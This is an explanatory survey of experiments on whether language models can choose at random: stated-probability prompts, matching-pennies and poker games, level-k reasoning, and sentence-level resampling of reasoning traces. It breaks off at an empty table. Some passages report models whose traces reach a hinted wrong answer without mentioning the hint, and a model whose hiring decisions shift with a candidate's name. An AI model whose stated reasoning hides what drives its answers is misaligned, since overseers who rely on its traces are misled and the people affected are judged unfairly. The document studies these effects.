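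However, GPT-4o wrote no reasoning in this condition, because the prompt told it to apply the steps silently and respond with only the result. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.43 must therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than from a written trace. When the researchers had the model write out a sampling procedure, which included making up a random number, the average distance was 0.48, and the distance for the fair coin returned to 0.435.

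Gu and colleagues switched reasoning off in tests that required models to choose every option with equal probability. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run with or without a thinking stage, to draw a number from 1 to 100. With thinking on, its answers were clearly biased but varied. With thinking off, it answered 42 every time. The Gemini models that allow users to disable thinking also failed without it. Reasoning therefore made Qwen3-8B's answers more varied, although it removed nearly all the variety from Qwen3.8's answers in the other experiment.

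The sampling settings may explain part of this. For Qwen3 models, Gu and colleagues generally used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p filter, which kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability. Suppose that 42 has a probability of 0.86 at a temperature of 1 and a single rival number has the rest. At 0.6, the probability of 42 rises just above 0.95, and the filter removes the rival. If these settings also applied when thinking was off, a model that put some probability on other numbers could still give the same number in every call. A reasoning trace involves hundreds of draws, and some of them can still vary after filtering and lead to different answers. Foster ran the open models with such filters off.

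Reasoning did not make the choices evenly distributed, though. In another test by Gu and colleagues, the prompt describes a security agent that must inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C about 70 percent of the time and server B about 30 percent. An attacker who knew this could target one of the other two servers and succeed 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent against an agent that followed the instruction.

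### Matching pennies over fifty rounds

In the experiments described so far, each answer came from a separate call with no record of earlier answers. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), models instead played repeated games against copies of themselves, including 50 rounds of matching pennies. The prompt gave the 50/50 mix as the equilibrium, so the models did not have to derive it. The four models were Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion.

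One experiment measured how far the two players' overall frequencies were from the equilibrium. In matching pennies, this distance is 0 if both players show heads exactly half the time and 1 if each always shows the same side. The three larger models had average distances of 0.00 to 0.06 when they answered directly and 0.25 to 0.59 when they reasoned step by step first. The smallest model's average fell from 0.43 to 0.34 with step-by-step reasoning. When the models could instead reason privately in a scratchpad, the averages for all four were between 0.11 and 0.21.

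Reasoning appeared to make the larger models much worse at mixing, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that these models reached the right frequencies by alternating between heads and tails at high rates. An opponent who notices the alternation can predict the next move. In one of their examples, a player won every round even though the distance from equilibrium was 0.00.

A distance of 0.02 also looks too small for random play. Two players who each tossed a fair coin 50 times would rarely get exactly 25 heads, and their average distance would be about 0.12. The scratchpad results are closer to what coins would produce, although the frequencies alone can't show whether the order of the moves was random.

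Foster found a similar pattern when models had a list of their earlier choices. In sequences of ten reasoned decisions with a stated probability of 1/2, five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time, but they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences. At a stated probability of 1/3, 44 of its 48 sequences contained the named letter exactly three times, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

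In a repeated game, a model can balance its next choice against its earlier moves, but in separate calls it has no record of them. Good frequencies in a repeated game therefore do not show that a model can mix its choices across separate calls. For the same reason, the rise from direct play to step-by-step reasoning in matching pennies may only mean that reasoning disrupted the alternation.

### Model generation and training

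Reasoning length has the smallest effects in the oldest models. The evidence is mixed on whether newer models, which have had more training to reason, choose the most probable option more consistently. The studies of older and newer models also differ in their prompts, target probabilities and decoder settings, so a difference in their results could have several causes.

GPT-4o came close to giving a single answer without writing any reasoning, so neither long traces nor recent training methods are necessary for this behaviour. Jang and colleagues also tested plain answers on the same five kinds of target with successive versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The average distance was 0.236 for the model that had only learned to predict text, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers,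 and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last stage most resembles the way developers train models to reason, but it added the least, and most of the increase came in the two earlier stages, while the model was learning to act as an assistant.

Gu and colleagues also compared models that can reason with the base models they were trained from, measuring the probability each model gave to ten digits when it had to choose one immediately. Neither base model gave any digit more than 14 percent. After further training, Qwen3-8B gave one digit 66 percent. The comparison covers all of the further training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the part aimed at reasoning.

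Without reasoning, a newer model can vary its answers more than an older one, which leaves more variation for reasoning to remove. In Jang and colleagues' plain-request test with a 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent answer in 77 percent of 200 calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. Qwen3.8, from 2026, gave some of the best answers without reasoning in any of these experiments.

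Comparisons within one model avoid most of these problems, but few exist. When the options had unequal probabilities, reasoning removed variation in two of the three open models Foster tested, and the third had no variation to remove. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with equally probable options and found that reasoning added variation.

### Does reasoning leave variation only when options are tied?

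This contrast suggests that a model that reasons first makes the same choice every time when one option is the most probable, but still varies its choice when the options are tied. None of these studies was designed to test this hypothesis.

At a stated probability of one half, Foster's six reasoning models all gave both letters, and the named letter made up between 51 and 90 percent of answers. Yang and Zhang tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 11 pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon". When each word was assigned 50 percent, the model gave both words for some pairs and strongly favoured one for others. When they lowered the first-listed word to 49 percent, the model never gave that word for any of the 11 pairs. The silent prompt for GPT-4o helped only on targets with ties, although it involved no written reasoning.

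The results at one half are weaker evidence than they seem, because they combine different versions of the prompt. If a model always gave J in half of the versions and always gave F in the other half, the overall split would be even although its answers to any single prompt never varied. Foster reports a separate figure for each listing order, covering six versions. If every version always produced one letter, these shares would be multiples of one sixth. Gemini's were 35 and 67 percent, close to two sixths and four sixths, so its answers may have hardly varied within a version. Qwen3.8's were 75 and 78 percent, which means that at least 32 of its 480 answers differed from the usual answer to the same version. The 40 answers per version that Foster collected could be used to check this directly.

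Foster's matching-pennies study reports how often two separate calls with exactly the same prompt led to the same choice. In the game, Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, and k sets Row's prize when Row plays Top and Column plays Left.

| Percentage of pairs that agree | Row, k = 2 | Column, k = 2 | Column, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, immediate | 77 | 64 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 99 | 58 | 95 |
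| Gemma 4, immediate | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 100 | 84 | 73 |
| Nemotron 3.5, immediate | 55 | 55 | 56 |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Correct mixing | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |

At k = 2 the game is symmetrical and the correct probabilities are equal for both players, so the hypothesis predicts variation. Reasoning did preserve or create some variation in Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 when they played Column. But when the models played Row, reasoning made all three choose the first-listed option nearly every time. Nemotron did this in both roles, even though its choices had varied a lot when it answered immediately, so a tie is not enough to preserve variation.

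At k = 4, Column should play Right 75 percent of the time, so Right is the mode and the hypothesis predicts a fixed choice. Qwen3.8 fits this prediction, since it chose Right in about 98 percent of its reasoned answers. Gemma 4 does not, since its agreement rate fell from 83 to 73 percent with reasoning and it still played Left 16 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also kept considerable variation, playing Left 19 and 34 percent of the time. These same models took the mode in all or nearly all of their answers when the prompt stated unequal probabilities directly.

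The game prompt differs in that it gives payoffs but no probabilities, so the model has more to work out in its reasoning. In some traces it chooses Right because Right has the higher probability in the equilibrium, and in others it chooses Left because of the players' combined earnings. Yang and Zhang saw something similar when they moved from stated probabilities to games. In their version of matching pennies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 still produced step functions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 produced irregular curves that were neither steps nor correct.

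A revised version of the hypothesis fits these cases better, though it is still an inference. With reasoning, the model chooses the same option almost every time if the same consideration determines the choice in nearly every trace and always favours that option. A stated probability above one half usually has this effect, and a habit of taking the first option in a tie can too. Choices still vary when different traces rely on different considerations. The proportions then depend on how often each consideration determines the choice, and they need not match the intended probabilities.

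## Arguments that turn a stated probability into a fixed choice

A model that has worked out that it should play Right 75 percent of the time still has to give one answer, and the probability alone does not determine which. Unless the model draws at random, it needs a further reason to choose one. The reasons that models write in their traces are mostly familiar, and each is sound for some decisions.

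Foster read 68 replies from the asymmetric matching-pennies game to see which reasons the models gave. The replies came from versions in which Row's prize for Top against Left was $400 or $800 (k = 4 or 8) and every other prize was $100 or $200.

| Model and role | Choice | Replies | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, Row | Top | 6 | Smallest possible regret; five also treat Left and Right as equally likely |
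| Qwen3.8, Column | Right | 6 | Right has the larger equilibrium probability; five also expect Row to go for the big prize |
| Gemma 4, Row | Top | 6 | Three judge Left likely enough; three note that Top has the same minimum and a larger maximum |
| Gemma 4, Column | Right | 5 | Row will go for the big prize, and Right has the larger equilibrium probability |
| Gemma 4, Column | Left | 5 | Own earnings are equal, and Left raises joint earnings |
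| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Row | Top | 8 | Left is likely enough |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Row | Bottom | 2 | Column will expect Row to go for the big prize |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Column | Right | 10 | Row will go for the big prize; five also cite the equilibrium probability |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Column | Right | 10 | Right has the larger equilibrium probability |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Column | Left | 10 | Left raises joint earnings |

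All 48 replies from Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Haiku computed the equilibrium mix and then justified a single action. Three Haiku replies got Column's own probabilities wrong or left them unfinished. The other 45 replies had the right probabilities but did not use them to randomize.

The table doesn't show how common each reason is. Foster took equal numbers of Left and Right replies from Gemma 4 and Haiku as Column, and chose the categories after looking at the data. For Gemini and Haiku, Foster could read only the visible reply and the provider's summary of the reasoning.

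### Choosing the more likely option

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. I have to give one answer.
2. B has probability 0.7 and A has probability 0.3.
3. The more likely answer is the better one to give.

The conclusion is B. This is correct when there is a hidden fact to guess. Suppose someone has drawn a ball from an urn that holds seven balls marked B and three marked A. A model that guesses B with probability q will be right with probability

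0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Suppose a model guesses the outcome of a draw from an urn that gives B 70 percent of the time. If it guesses B with probability q, its chance of being right is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This increases with q, so the model should always guess B, and it will be right 70 percent of the time. If it guessed B only 70 percent of the time, to match the urn, it would be right 58 percent of the time. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses the same rule as its standard for a task in which players work out which of four buttons is biased. The best guess is the button with the highest probability given the evidence so far.

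People often fail to follow this rule. They tend to choose each option about as often as it occurs, which is called probability matching. Foster points out that Gemma 4 showed the opposite tendency when it answered immediately. It always chose the more likely letter when the stated probabilities were unequal, which would have been the best strategy in a guessing game.

But Foster's prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability. There was nothing to guess and neither letter was "better", so the third premise has no meaning there. In the urn game, the total score is the sum of the scores for each guess, so the best policy is to make the best guess every time. An instruction about probabilities concerns how often each answer appears across all the calls, so no single answer has a score for the model to maximize.

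In the gene-mapping task, both goals use the same numbers, so they are easy to confuse. The five models that Yang and Zhang tested worked out that they should assign an ambiguous read to gene A 40 percent of the time, but they almost never assigned it to gene A.

Suppose that, besides the 1,000 clear reads from A and 1,500 from B, there are 500 ambiguous ones, 200 of which come from A. If the model always answers B, it will assign 60 percent of the ambiguous reads correctly. Randomizing 40/60 would get only about 52 percent right (0.4² + 0.6²). But the prompt's stated goal is for the results to mirror the true activity of the two genes. Always answering B gives totals of 1,000 and 2,000, which lowers A's share from 40 percent to 33 percent. Randomizing gives about 1,200 and 1,800, which keeps A's share at about 40 percent. The error in the totals from always answering B grows with the number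 of ambiguous reads.

The prompt may encourage the confusion by ending with an instruction that the model must pick A or B "for this independent task", which sounds like a request for the best guess about one read. The model needs to randomize only because it cannot assign 0.4 of a read to A.

In a game, the equilibrium probability is even less of a reason to choose an action. Of the 31 Column replies in Foster's sample that chose Right, 26 cited its larger equilibrium probability. At k = 4 that probability is 75 percent, which is the frequency of Right that makes Top and Bottom equally good for Row, not the chance that Right is the correct move. If Row is also playing its equilibrium strategy, Left and Right earn Column the same amount.

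Models sometimes support the first premise by writing that they cannot randomize. Foster searched for such statements in the models' reasoning on the task with stated probabilities. They appeared in 88 percent of replies from Nemotron 3.5, 68 percent from Qwen3.8, 45 percent from Haiku, 5 percent from Gemma 4, 2 percent from GPT-6 Luna and none from Gemini. Yet all six models chose the more likely letter in nearly every reply, so a model can stop randomizing without writing that it is unable to randomize.

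Yang and Zhang suspect that the habit of turning a stated probability into a fixed choice comes from reinforcement learning on questions with verifiable answers, where committing to the most probable answer is rewarded. This is plausible, but Jang and colleagues' OLMo 2 results give it limited support, because most of that model's loss of variety came in earlier stages of training.

### Both actions pay the same

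The second argument starts from the correct game theory result that, in equilibrium, the opponent's mix of actions makes my two actions equally good. The conclusion is that I can pick one instead of randomizing, since I lose nothing by choosing either.

At k = 4, if Row plays Top half the time, Left and Right each pay Column $100 half the time and $200 half the time, for an average of $150. Column therefore loses nothing on average by choosing Right in one call, or in a thousand calls, provided that Row keeps playing Top half the time whatever Column does.

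Row has no reason to do that once every Column call plays Right. Row can then earn $200 from Bottom and only $100 from Top, so if Row notices, it will switch to Bottom, and Column's earnings will fall from $150 to $100. The equality that justified the fixed choice depended on Row not expecting that choice. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) explains that indifference is a consequence of the equilibrium, and that players need to mix because fixed patterns can reveal information an opponent can exploit. A model that concludes from the indifference that mixing is unnecessary removes the condition that produced the indifference.

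The argument can also fail when there is no opponent. Take the absent-minded driver, who plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction and therefore puts probability 0.6 on being at the first. Suppose he takes it for granted that the plan will govern the other junction. If he exits now, he expects

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

If he continues from the first junction, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and reach the motel otherwise, which is worth 2 on average. Continuing therefore gives

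0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs, so a single call in the driver's position could choose either without loss. But if every call reasons this way, the payoff for the trip drops from 4/3 to 1 if they all choose "continue", or to 0 if they all choose "exit". Because the calls share a prompt and a model, an argument that leads one call to an action is likely to lead many of the others to the same action.

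In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested how much this hurts results in practice. They generated 50 new two-player card games with betting and computed the equilibrium of 27. Ten models then played against the equilibrium strategies, which do not adapt to their opponent. The strongest models broke even and no model won. On 24 of the solved games, GPT-6 Astra's choices were optimal against equilibrium play 99 percent of the time.

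Shadarevian and colleagues also gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium strategy randomizes between actions. Astra gave more than one answer in only 9 percent of these situations. The researchers conclude that no model randomizes as the equilibrium does, although the difference measured for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. The Google models' answers are weak evidence because a fixed random seed made them repeat.

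So Astra played fixed actions where it should have mixed, and against an opponent that never adapts it lost nothing, as the indifference argument predicts. An opponent who responded to its fixed choices could gain about 0.02 chips per deal if all other play stayed at equilibrium. The corresponding figures were 0.06 on average for the top group of models and 0.13 for the weakest group. These amounts are small, given that in one example each player puts in 3 chips before the betting starts. In matching pennies, where the mixed decision is the entire game, the same habit can reduce Column's earnings by a third.

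One of the solved games shows a different weakness in the argument, which is that two actions can be equally good against an equilibrium opponent but not against the actual one. The game has three cards, J, Q and K, and both players know who holds the Q. Astra and GPT-5.4 each derived the equilibrium in their traces: a player with the K bets, a player with the J bluffs with probability 9/13, and the player with the Q does equally well by calling or folding. But the actual opponents weren't playing the equilibrium. Players who bet almost always had the K, so folding the Q was clearly better, and GPT-5.4 folded. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called with the Q.

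### Breaking the tie with joint earnings

Even where the indifference argument is valid, it gives no reason to choose Left over Right. The reasoning in 15 of Foster's sampled replies, five from Gemma 4 and ten from Haiku, was that Column should play Left because Column does equally well either way and Left gives the two players more in total.

The arithmetic is right. When Row plays Top half the time at k = 4, the players together earn an average of $400 if Column plays Left and $300 if Column plays Right. In a single decision with a real tie, helping the other participant at no cost to oneself is a good reason to prefer one action.

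Gemma 4 reached the tie by a different argument, which contains a mistake. Its replies relied on the assumption that Row would respond optimally to whatever Column chose. Row would then answer Left with Top and Right with Bottom, and Column would earn $100 in both cases. But the players choose at the same time, so Row can respond to Column's choice only by predicting it. The $100 that Gemma 4 treated as unavoidable is what Column earns if Row predicts correctly, which is $50 less than Column's equilibrium earnings of $150.

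Applying the tie-break on every call fails for the same reason as any other fixed choice, because Row will learn to play Top. Always choosing Left could be right for a model that cares enough about joint earnings, since it is then playing for different stakes. If it cares only a little, as a tie-breaker implies, its own mix shouldn't change. Suppose Column values each dollar that Row earns at ten cents. At k = 4, Row should then play Top 56 percent of the time instead of 50, because that is the mix that leaves Column indifferent. Column should still play Left 25 percent of the time, because that probability depends on Row's payoffs, which haven't changed.

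When some traces rely on joint earnings and others on the equilibrium probability, the choices vary, but not in the right proportions. As k rises from 4 to 8, the correct probability of Left falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, but Gemma 4's and Haiku's shares of Left changed by less than three percentage points.

A model can also break a tie without giving any substantive reason. At k = 2 the game is symmetrical, and some form of the word "arbitrary" appeared in 98.5 percent of Qwen3.8's reasoning as Row and 96.5 percent of Nemotron's. Both models then chose the first-listed action almost every time. A choice can be arbitrary, in that no reason favours either option, without being random. Random choices would vary from one call to the next, and these hardly did.

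Word counts like these can mislead about a model's reasons. Foster's search for joint earnings matched any use of "joint", "combined" or "total", and it found one of them in 98 percent of Qwen3.8's Column replies at k = 4. Yet Qwen3.8 played Left in only about 2 percent of those replies, so it evidently often used such words without basing its choice on joint earnings. Reading the replies in full, as Foster did for the 68, gives better evidence of how a model justified its choice, though the justification may differ from what caused the choice.

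### Outguessing the opponent

A player can also reason by predicting what the opponent will do. Economists describe this with level-k models, where k is the number of reasoning steps, not the prize multiplier in Foster's game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the standard definition. A level-0 player does not reason strategically. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Each level normally leads to one definite action.

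Yang and Zhang print a full trace of this kind from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt casts the model as the head of a startup that must position its product as Luxury or Affordable, while a dominant incumbent makes the same choice at the same time. The startup earns $10 million if it chooses Luxury and the incumbent chooses Affordable, $15 million if the reverse happens, and nothing if they match. The incumbent wants to drive it out of business. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in three steps:

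1. The startup is tempted by the $15 million, so it leans towards Affordable.
2. The incumbent foresees this and also chooses Affordable, which leaves the startup with nothing.
3. The startup foresees that in turn and chooses Luxury, for $10 million.

Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped there and answered Luxury, describing this as a "very high probability of walking away with $10M". The third step is valid if the incumbent stops at the second. But an incumbent who thinks one step further will also choose Luxury, leaving the startup with nothing. The startup should then go back to Affordable, and the recommendation keeps switching with each further round of reasoning. The trace contains no reason to stop at the third step. The model rejected Affordable because it was the obvious choice and therefore easy to predict, but anyone who follows the same three steps, including another copy of the model, can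 also easily predict Luxury.

The equilibrium avoids this regress. If the startup chooses Luxury with probability x, it earns an average of $15(1 − x) million when the incumbent chooses Luxury and $10x million when the incumbent chooses Affordable. These are equal at x = 0.6, where the startup can expect $6 million whatever the incumbent does. The correct mix therefore favors Luxury, so someone who sees only this answer could mistake it for the result of the "more likely option" argument. Yang and Zhang report that models considered the equilibrium much less often with this business story than in plain matching pennies, although the two games have almost the same structure.

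A startup that is unsure how far ahead the incumbent is thinking still usually has a single best choice rather than a mix. If it believes that the incumbent will choose Affordable with probability b, Luxury is worth 10b million and Affordable 15(1 − b) million. Luxury is better if b is above 0.6, Affordable is better if b is below 0.6, and the two are equal only at exactly 0.6. Messages between human teammates in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) follow a similar pattern. In one game, where the aim is to choose the box one to the left of the opponent's, a level-1 player expects everyone to choose 20 and proposes 11, the box beside it. A more sophisticated player expects some opponents to choose 20 and others 11, and narrows the choice to 11 or 12, but gives no probabilities for choosing between them.

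Many of the Row replies in Foster's sample contain a short version of the same reasoning. Top is the better action for Row if Column plays Left with a probability above 1/k. Eight Gemini replies and three Gemma 4 replies put the probability above 1/k and chose Top. Five Qwen3.8 replies treated Left and Right as equally likely, which also puts Left above 1/k. But in equilibrium, Column plays Left with probability 1/k. A model that computes the equilibrium and then assigns Left a higher probability has replaced the equilibrium with a guess about the opponent. The guess may be reasonable, since real opponents often don't play the equilibrium, but it has to be right about the particular opponent.

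Gemini's predictions were inconsistent between roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and played Right. Foster notes that these are the choices of a level-1 Row and a level-2 Column. If these two played each other, Row would earn $100 from Top but would have earned $200 from Bottom.

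This kind of reasoning can still produce varied choices if traces stop at different depths. In two of its ten replies as Row, Gemini reasoned one step further than in the others, to Column's move to Right, and chose Bottom. At k = 4 Gemini played Top 64 percent of the time overall, closer to the correct 50 percent than any other reasoning model in that role. This may only reflect traces stopping at different depths, since at k = 8, where the correct figure is still 50 percent, it played Top 99 percent of the time.

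*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied a model in 250 repeated games, 50 against each type of opponent, in which it could cooperate or defect. The model generally formed a belief about its opponent before it committed to an action, and for every type of opponent, beliefs were more strongly linked to later actions than actions were to later beliefs. The model had to work out which policy its opponent was following, so reasoning from a belief to a best response was appropriate, and it generally improved the model's choices. In matching pennies, the same order of reasoning leads to a fixed action once the model settles on a prediction.

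### How closely the answer follows the written conclusion

All four arguments end in a written conclusion such as "choose Right". They can make the model's choice fixed only if its answer follows that conclusion. The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether it does.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and write a line stating their decision before submitting the move in a separate format. The move contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62 percent of replies that included the decision line.

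When Wang instead used a simple program that searches for phrases to extract the conclusion from the free text of the reasoning, the mismatch appeared to be 26 percent for Haiku and 22 percent for Flash-Lite. Most of this was measurement error. If a model writes that it could call but that raising is stronger, such a program will often pick out the wrong action.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result for Gemma 2 27B, an older open model. The model repeatedly chose among coloured buttons that gave random rewards. The researchers told it to use the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which values each button at its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more often. An untried button has an infinite value, so the algorithm tries every button once before repeating any. The model had to compute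 these values and then act on them.

In 87 percent of replies, the button with the highest computed value was the correct one. Schmied and colleagues found that the model still chose the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58 percent of these replies, and chose the button with the highest computed value in only 21 percent.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. Its introduction gives 64 percent instead of 58, and an appendix gives 89 percent instead of 87. The description of the results chart also suggests that 58 and 21 percent may be shares of all replies, in which case they would be about 67 and 24 percent of the replies with correctly computed values. On any of these readings, the model usually acted against values it had computed correctly.

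The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. Wang's low figures come from comparing the stated conclusion with the move, while Schmied and colleagues compare the computed values with the move. In the one full reply they print, the model had tried only blue and green. It gave them values of about 1.17 and 1.47, and every other button an infinite value. (Its arithmetic for blue and green was off, but this didn't affect the ranking.) It then contradicted these numbers by writing that green had the highest value, and followed that conclusion by choosing green. Schmied and colleagues don't report how often this happened in other replies, so this example can't establish where the whole gap arises.

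Wang's poker data show the same kind of failure on a larger scale. In a separate run, Haiku 4.5 had to write its estimated chance of winning, the chance it would need for a call to pay off, the decision rule and its decision before each move. The rule was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. In one reply, Haiku wrote 0.42 and 0.167 and restated the rule correctly, but decided to call, saying the hand was marginal.

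Wang could classify 653 of Haiku's decisions that differed from the reference strategy. In 218 of them, or 33.4 percent, Haiku had estimated its chances well but drew a conclusion that its own rule did not support. All but one of these errors were too cautious. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share was 8.4 percent, and its mistakes came more often from poor estimates.

Matching a move to the decision line before it is a fairly easy test, since the model only has to repeat what it has just written. But this is the step that matters for mixing. If a trace concludes "choose Right" and the model reliably repeats its conclusion, the probability of Right after that trace is close to 1, whatever probabilities appear earlier in the text. In Foster's 45 replies with correct equilibrium probabilities, a reason for one action then determined the choice, which is consistent with this.

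In the poker and button tasks, the model's numbers and its rule imply a single action, so a model can correct itself by applying the rule more strictly. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand, it misapplied the rule in 6.8 percent of decisions, down from 13.9 percent. But an instruction to choose A with 40 percent probability doesn't imply a single action, so a model can't carry it out mechanically unless it also has a random number to compare with 0.4.

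## How single sentences and incidental details shift the outcome

If a model's answer nearly always follows its written conclusion, the probability of each answer depends on the sentences that lead to that conclusion. Researchers measure the effect of a single sentence by resampling. For a yes-or-no decision, this works as follows:

1. Generate a complete trace.
2. Cut it just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and record how often it answers yes.
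3. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
4. Subtract the first rate from the second.

Suppose a model judging job candidates answers yes in 46 percent of continuations that start just before a particular sentence and in 26 percent of those that start just after it, so the sentence has an effect of −20 points. If the model writes a sentence like this at that point one time in five, the yes rate after the other sentences it could write must average 51 percent, because 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 51 = 46. The effects of all the possible next sentences, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, which is the fair-game property again.

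The estimates are noisy. With 100 continuations on each side and rates near one half, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so researchers need many continuations or an average over many similar sentences.

### Forking tokens

An earlier version of the method worked on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through an answer by GPT-3.5 token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5 percent, they substituted it and generated 30 continuations. They called a token a "forking token" if replacing it led to a very different outcome. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

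For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and almost all continuations from there gave her as the final answer. Someone who looked only at the last token would have seen nearly 100 percent confidence in an answer that was far from certain at the start.

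Bigelow and colleagues looked for such abrupt changes in answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one in 63 percent of answers on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43 percent on a general knowledge test and 27 percent on school mathematics. They found none on CoinFlip, a task that asks the model to keep track of which side of a coin is up. Some changes came at tokens that look unimportant. In one mathematics problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add a detail that the solution didn't need.

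Later work studied sentences rather than tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty affect the final answer more than those that calculate or recall a fact.

### Remarks about a résumé

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a hiring decision. They gave Qwen3-8B a résumé and a short description of a mid-level IT job and asked whether to interview the candidate. They ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight whose answers varied. The yes rate for these prompts averaged 46.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 45 percent of the time, although nobody had asked the model to randomize.

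The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, and resampled once from every sentence. A single continuation is weak evidence about a sentence's effect, so they sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 groups by meaning and averaged within each group. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for example because an earlier job was more senior, were among the common sentences that pushed most strongly towards no. Mentioning something unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual in English and Spanish, often hurt the candidate too.

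The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on the answer, because earlier sentences had already determined it. Traces containing the sentence still ended in no 99 percent of the time, so looking only at which sentences appear alongside a no would have been misleading.

The résumés differed only in the names, which were stereotypically Black or white and male or female. Macar and colleagues compared Black women with white men and found that the model wrote some remarks more often for one group. These differences in frequency correlated weakly (0.25) with the remarks' effects on the decision. In a regression, the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in yes rates. That figure may overstate their causal effect, because the regression did not use resampling and could credit sentences that merely accompany a decision. Still, a name can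 apparently change the overall distribution of choices by changing how often the model makes certain remarks, even if the trace never mentions ethnicity or gender.

### A hint that the trace never mentions

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

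They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that trace, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added more, without a jump at any one sentence.

Part of this rise comes from selection, because every chosen trace ended in the hinted answer and the rate had to climb by the end. But selection doesn't explain why the rate climbed gradually, or why the model without the hint continued the biased reasoning in the same direction. Macar and colleagues describe this as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 percent less often when the model was given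 a hint.

### The order and names of the options

Details with no bearing on a decision, such as the order in which the actions are listed, can also determine it. In Foster's matching-pennies game with k = 2, where the payoffs favour neither action, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies as Row. Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

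Gemma 4 nevertheless played Top in exactly half of its replies, which is the equilibrium probability. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts and second in the other half, and Gemma 4 chose Top only when it was listed first, and did so every time. The even split therefore came from the design of the experiment, and an opponent who knew the order in the prompt would have won every round.

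A model can choose each action about half the time overall even when its choice depends heavily on the version of the prompt. In the games with a base prize of $100, all of the variance in Gemma 4's choices as Row lay between different versions of the prompt, compared with about 60 percent as Column. For Qwen3.8 as Column the figure was about 15 percent, so most of its variation came from different traces written for the same prompt. All three totals are within about a point of 50 percent, but only variation within a prompt can help someone who sends the same prompt many times.

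The order and labels of the actions also affect the choice. When Qwen3.8 played Column in this game, it chose J in 49 percent of 80 replies when the prompt listed J before F, and F in 79 percent when the prompt listed F first. The table shows how often the open models chose the first-listed action, and how often they chose one letter over another, across all of Foster's games. Every figure would be 50 percent if order and letters had no effect.

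| Model and mode | First-listed action | J rather than F | W rather than Z |
|---|---|---|---|
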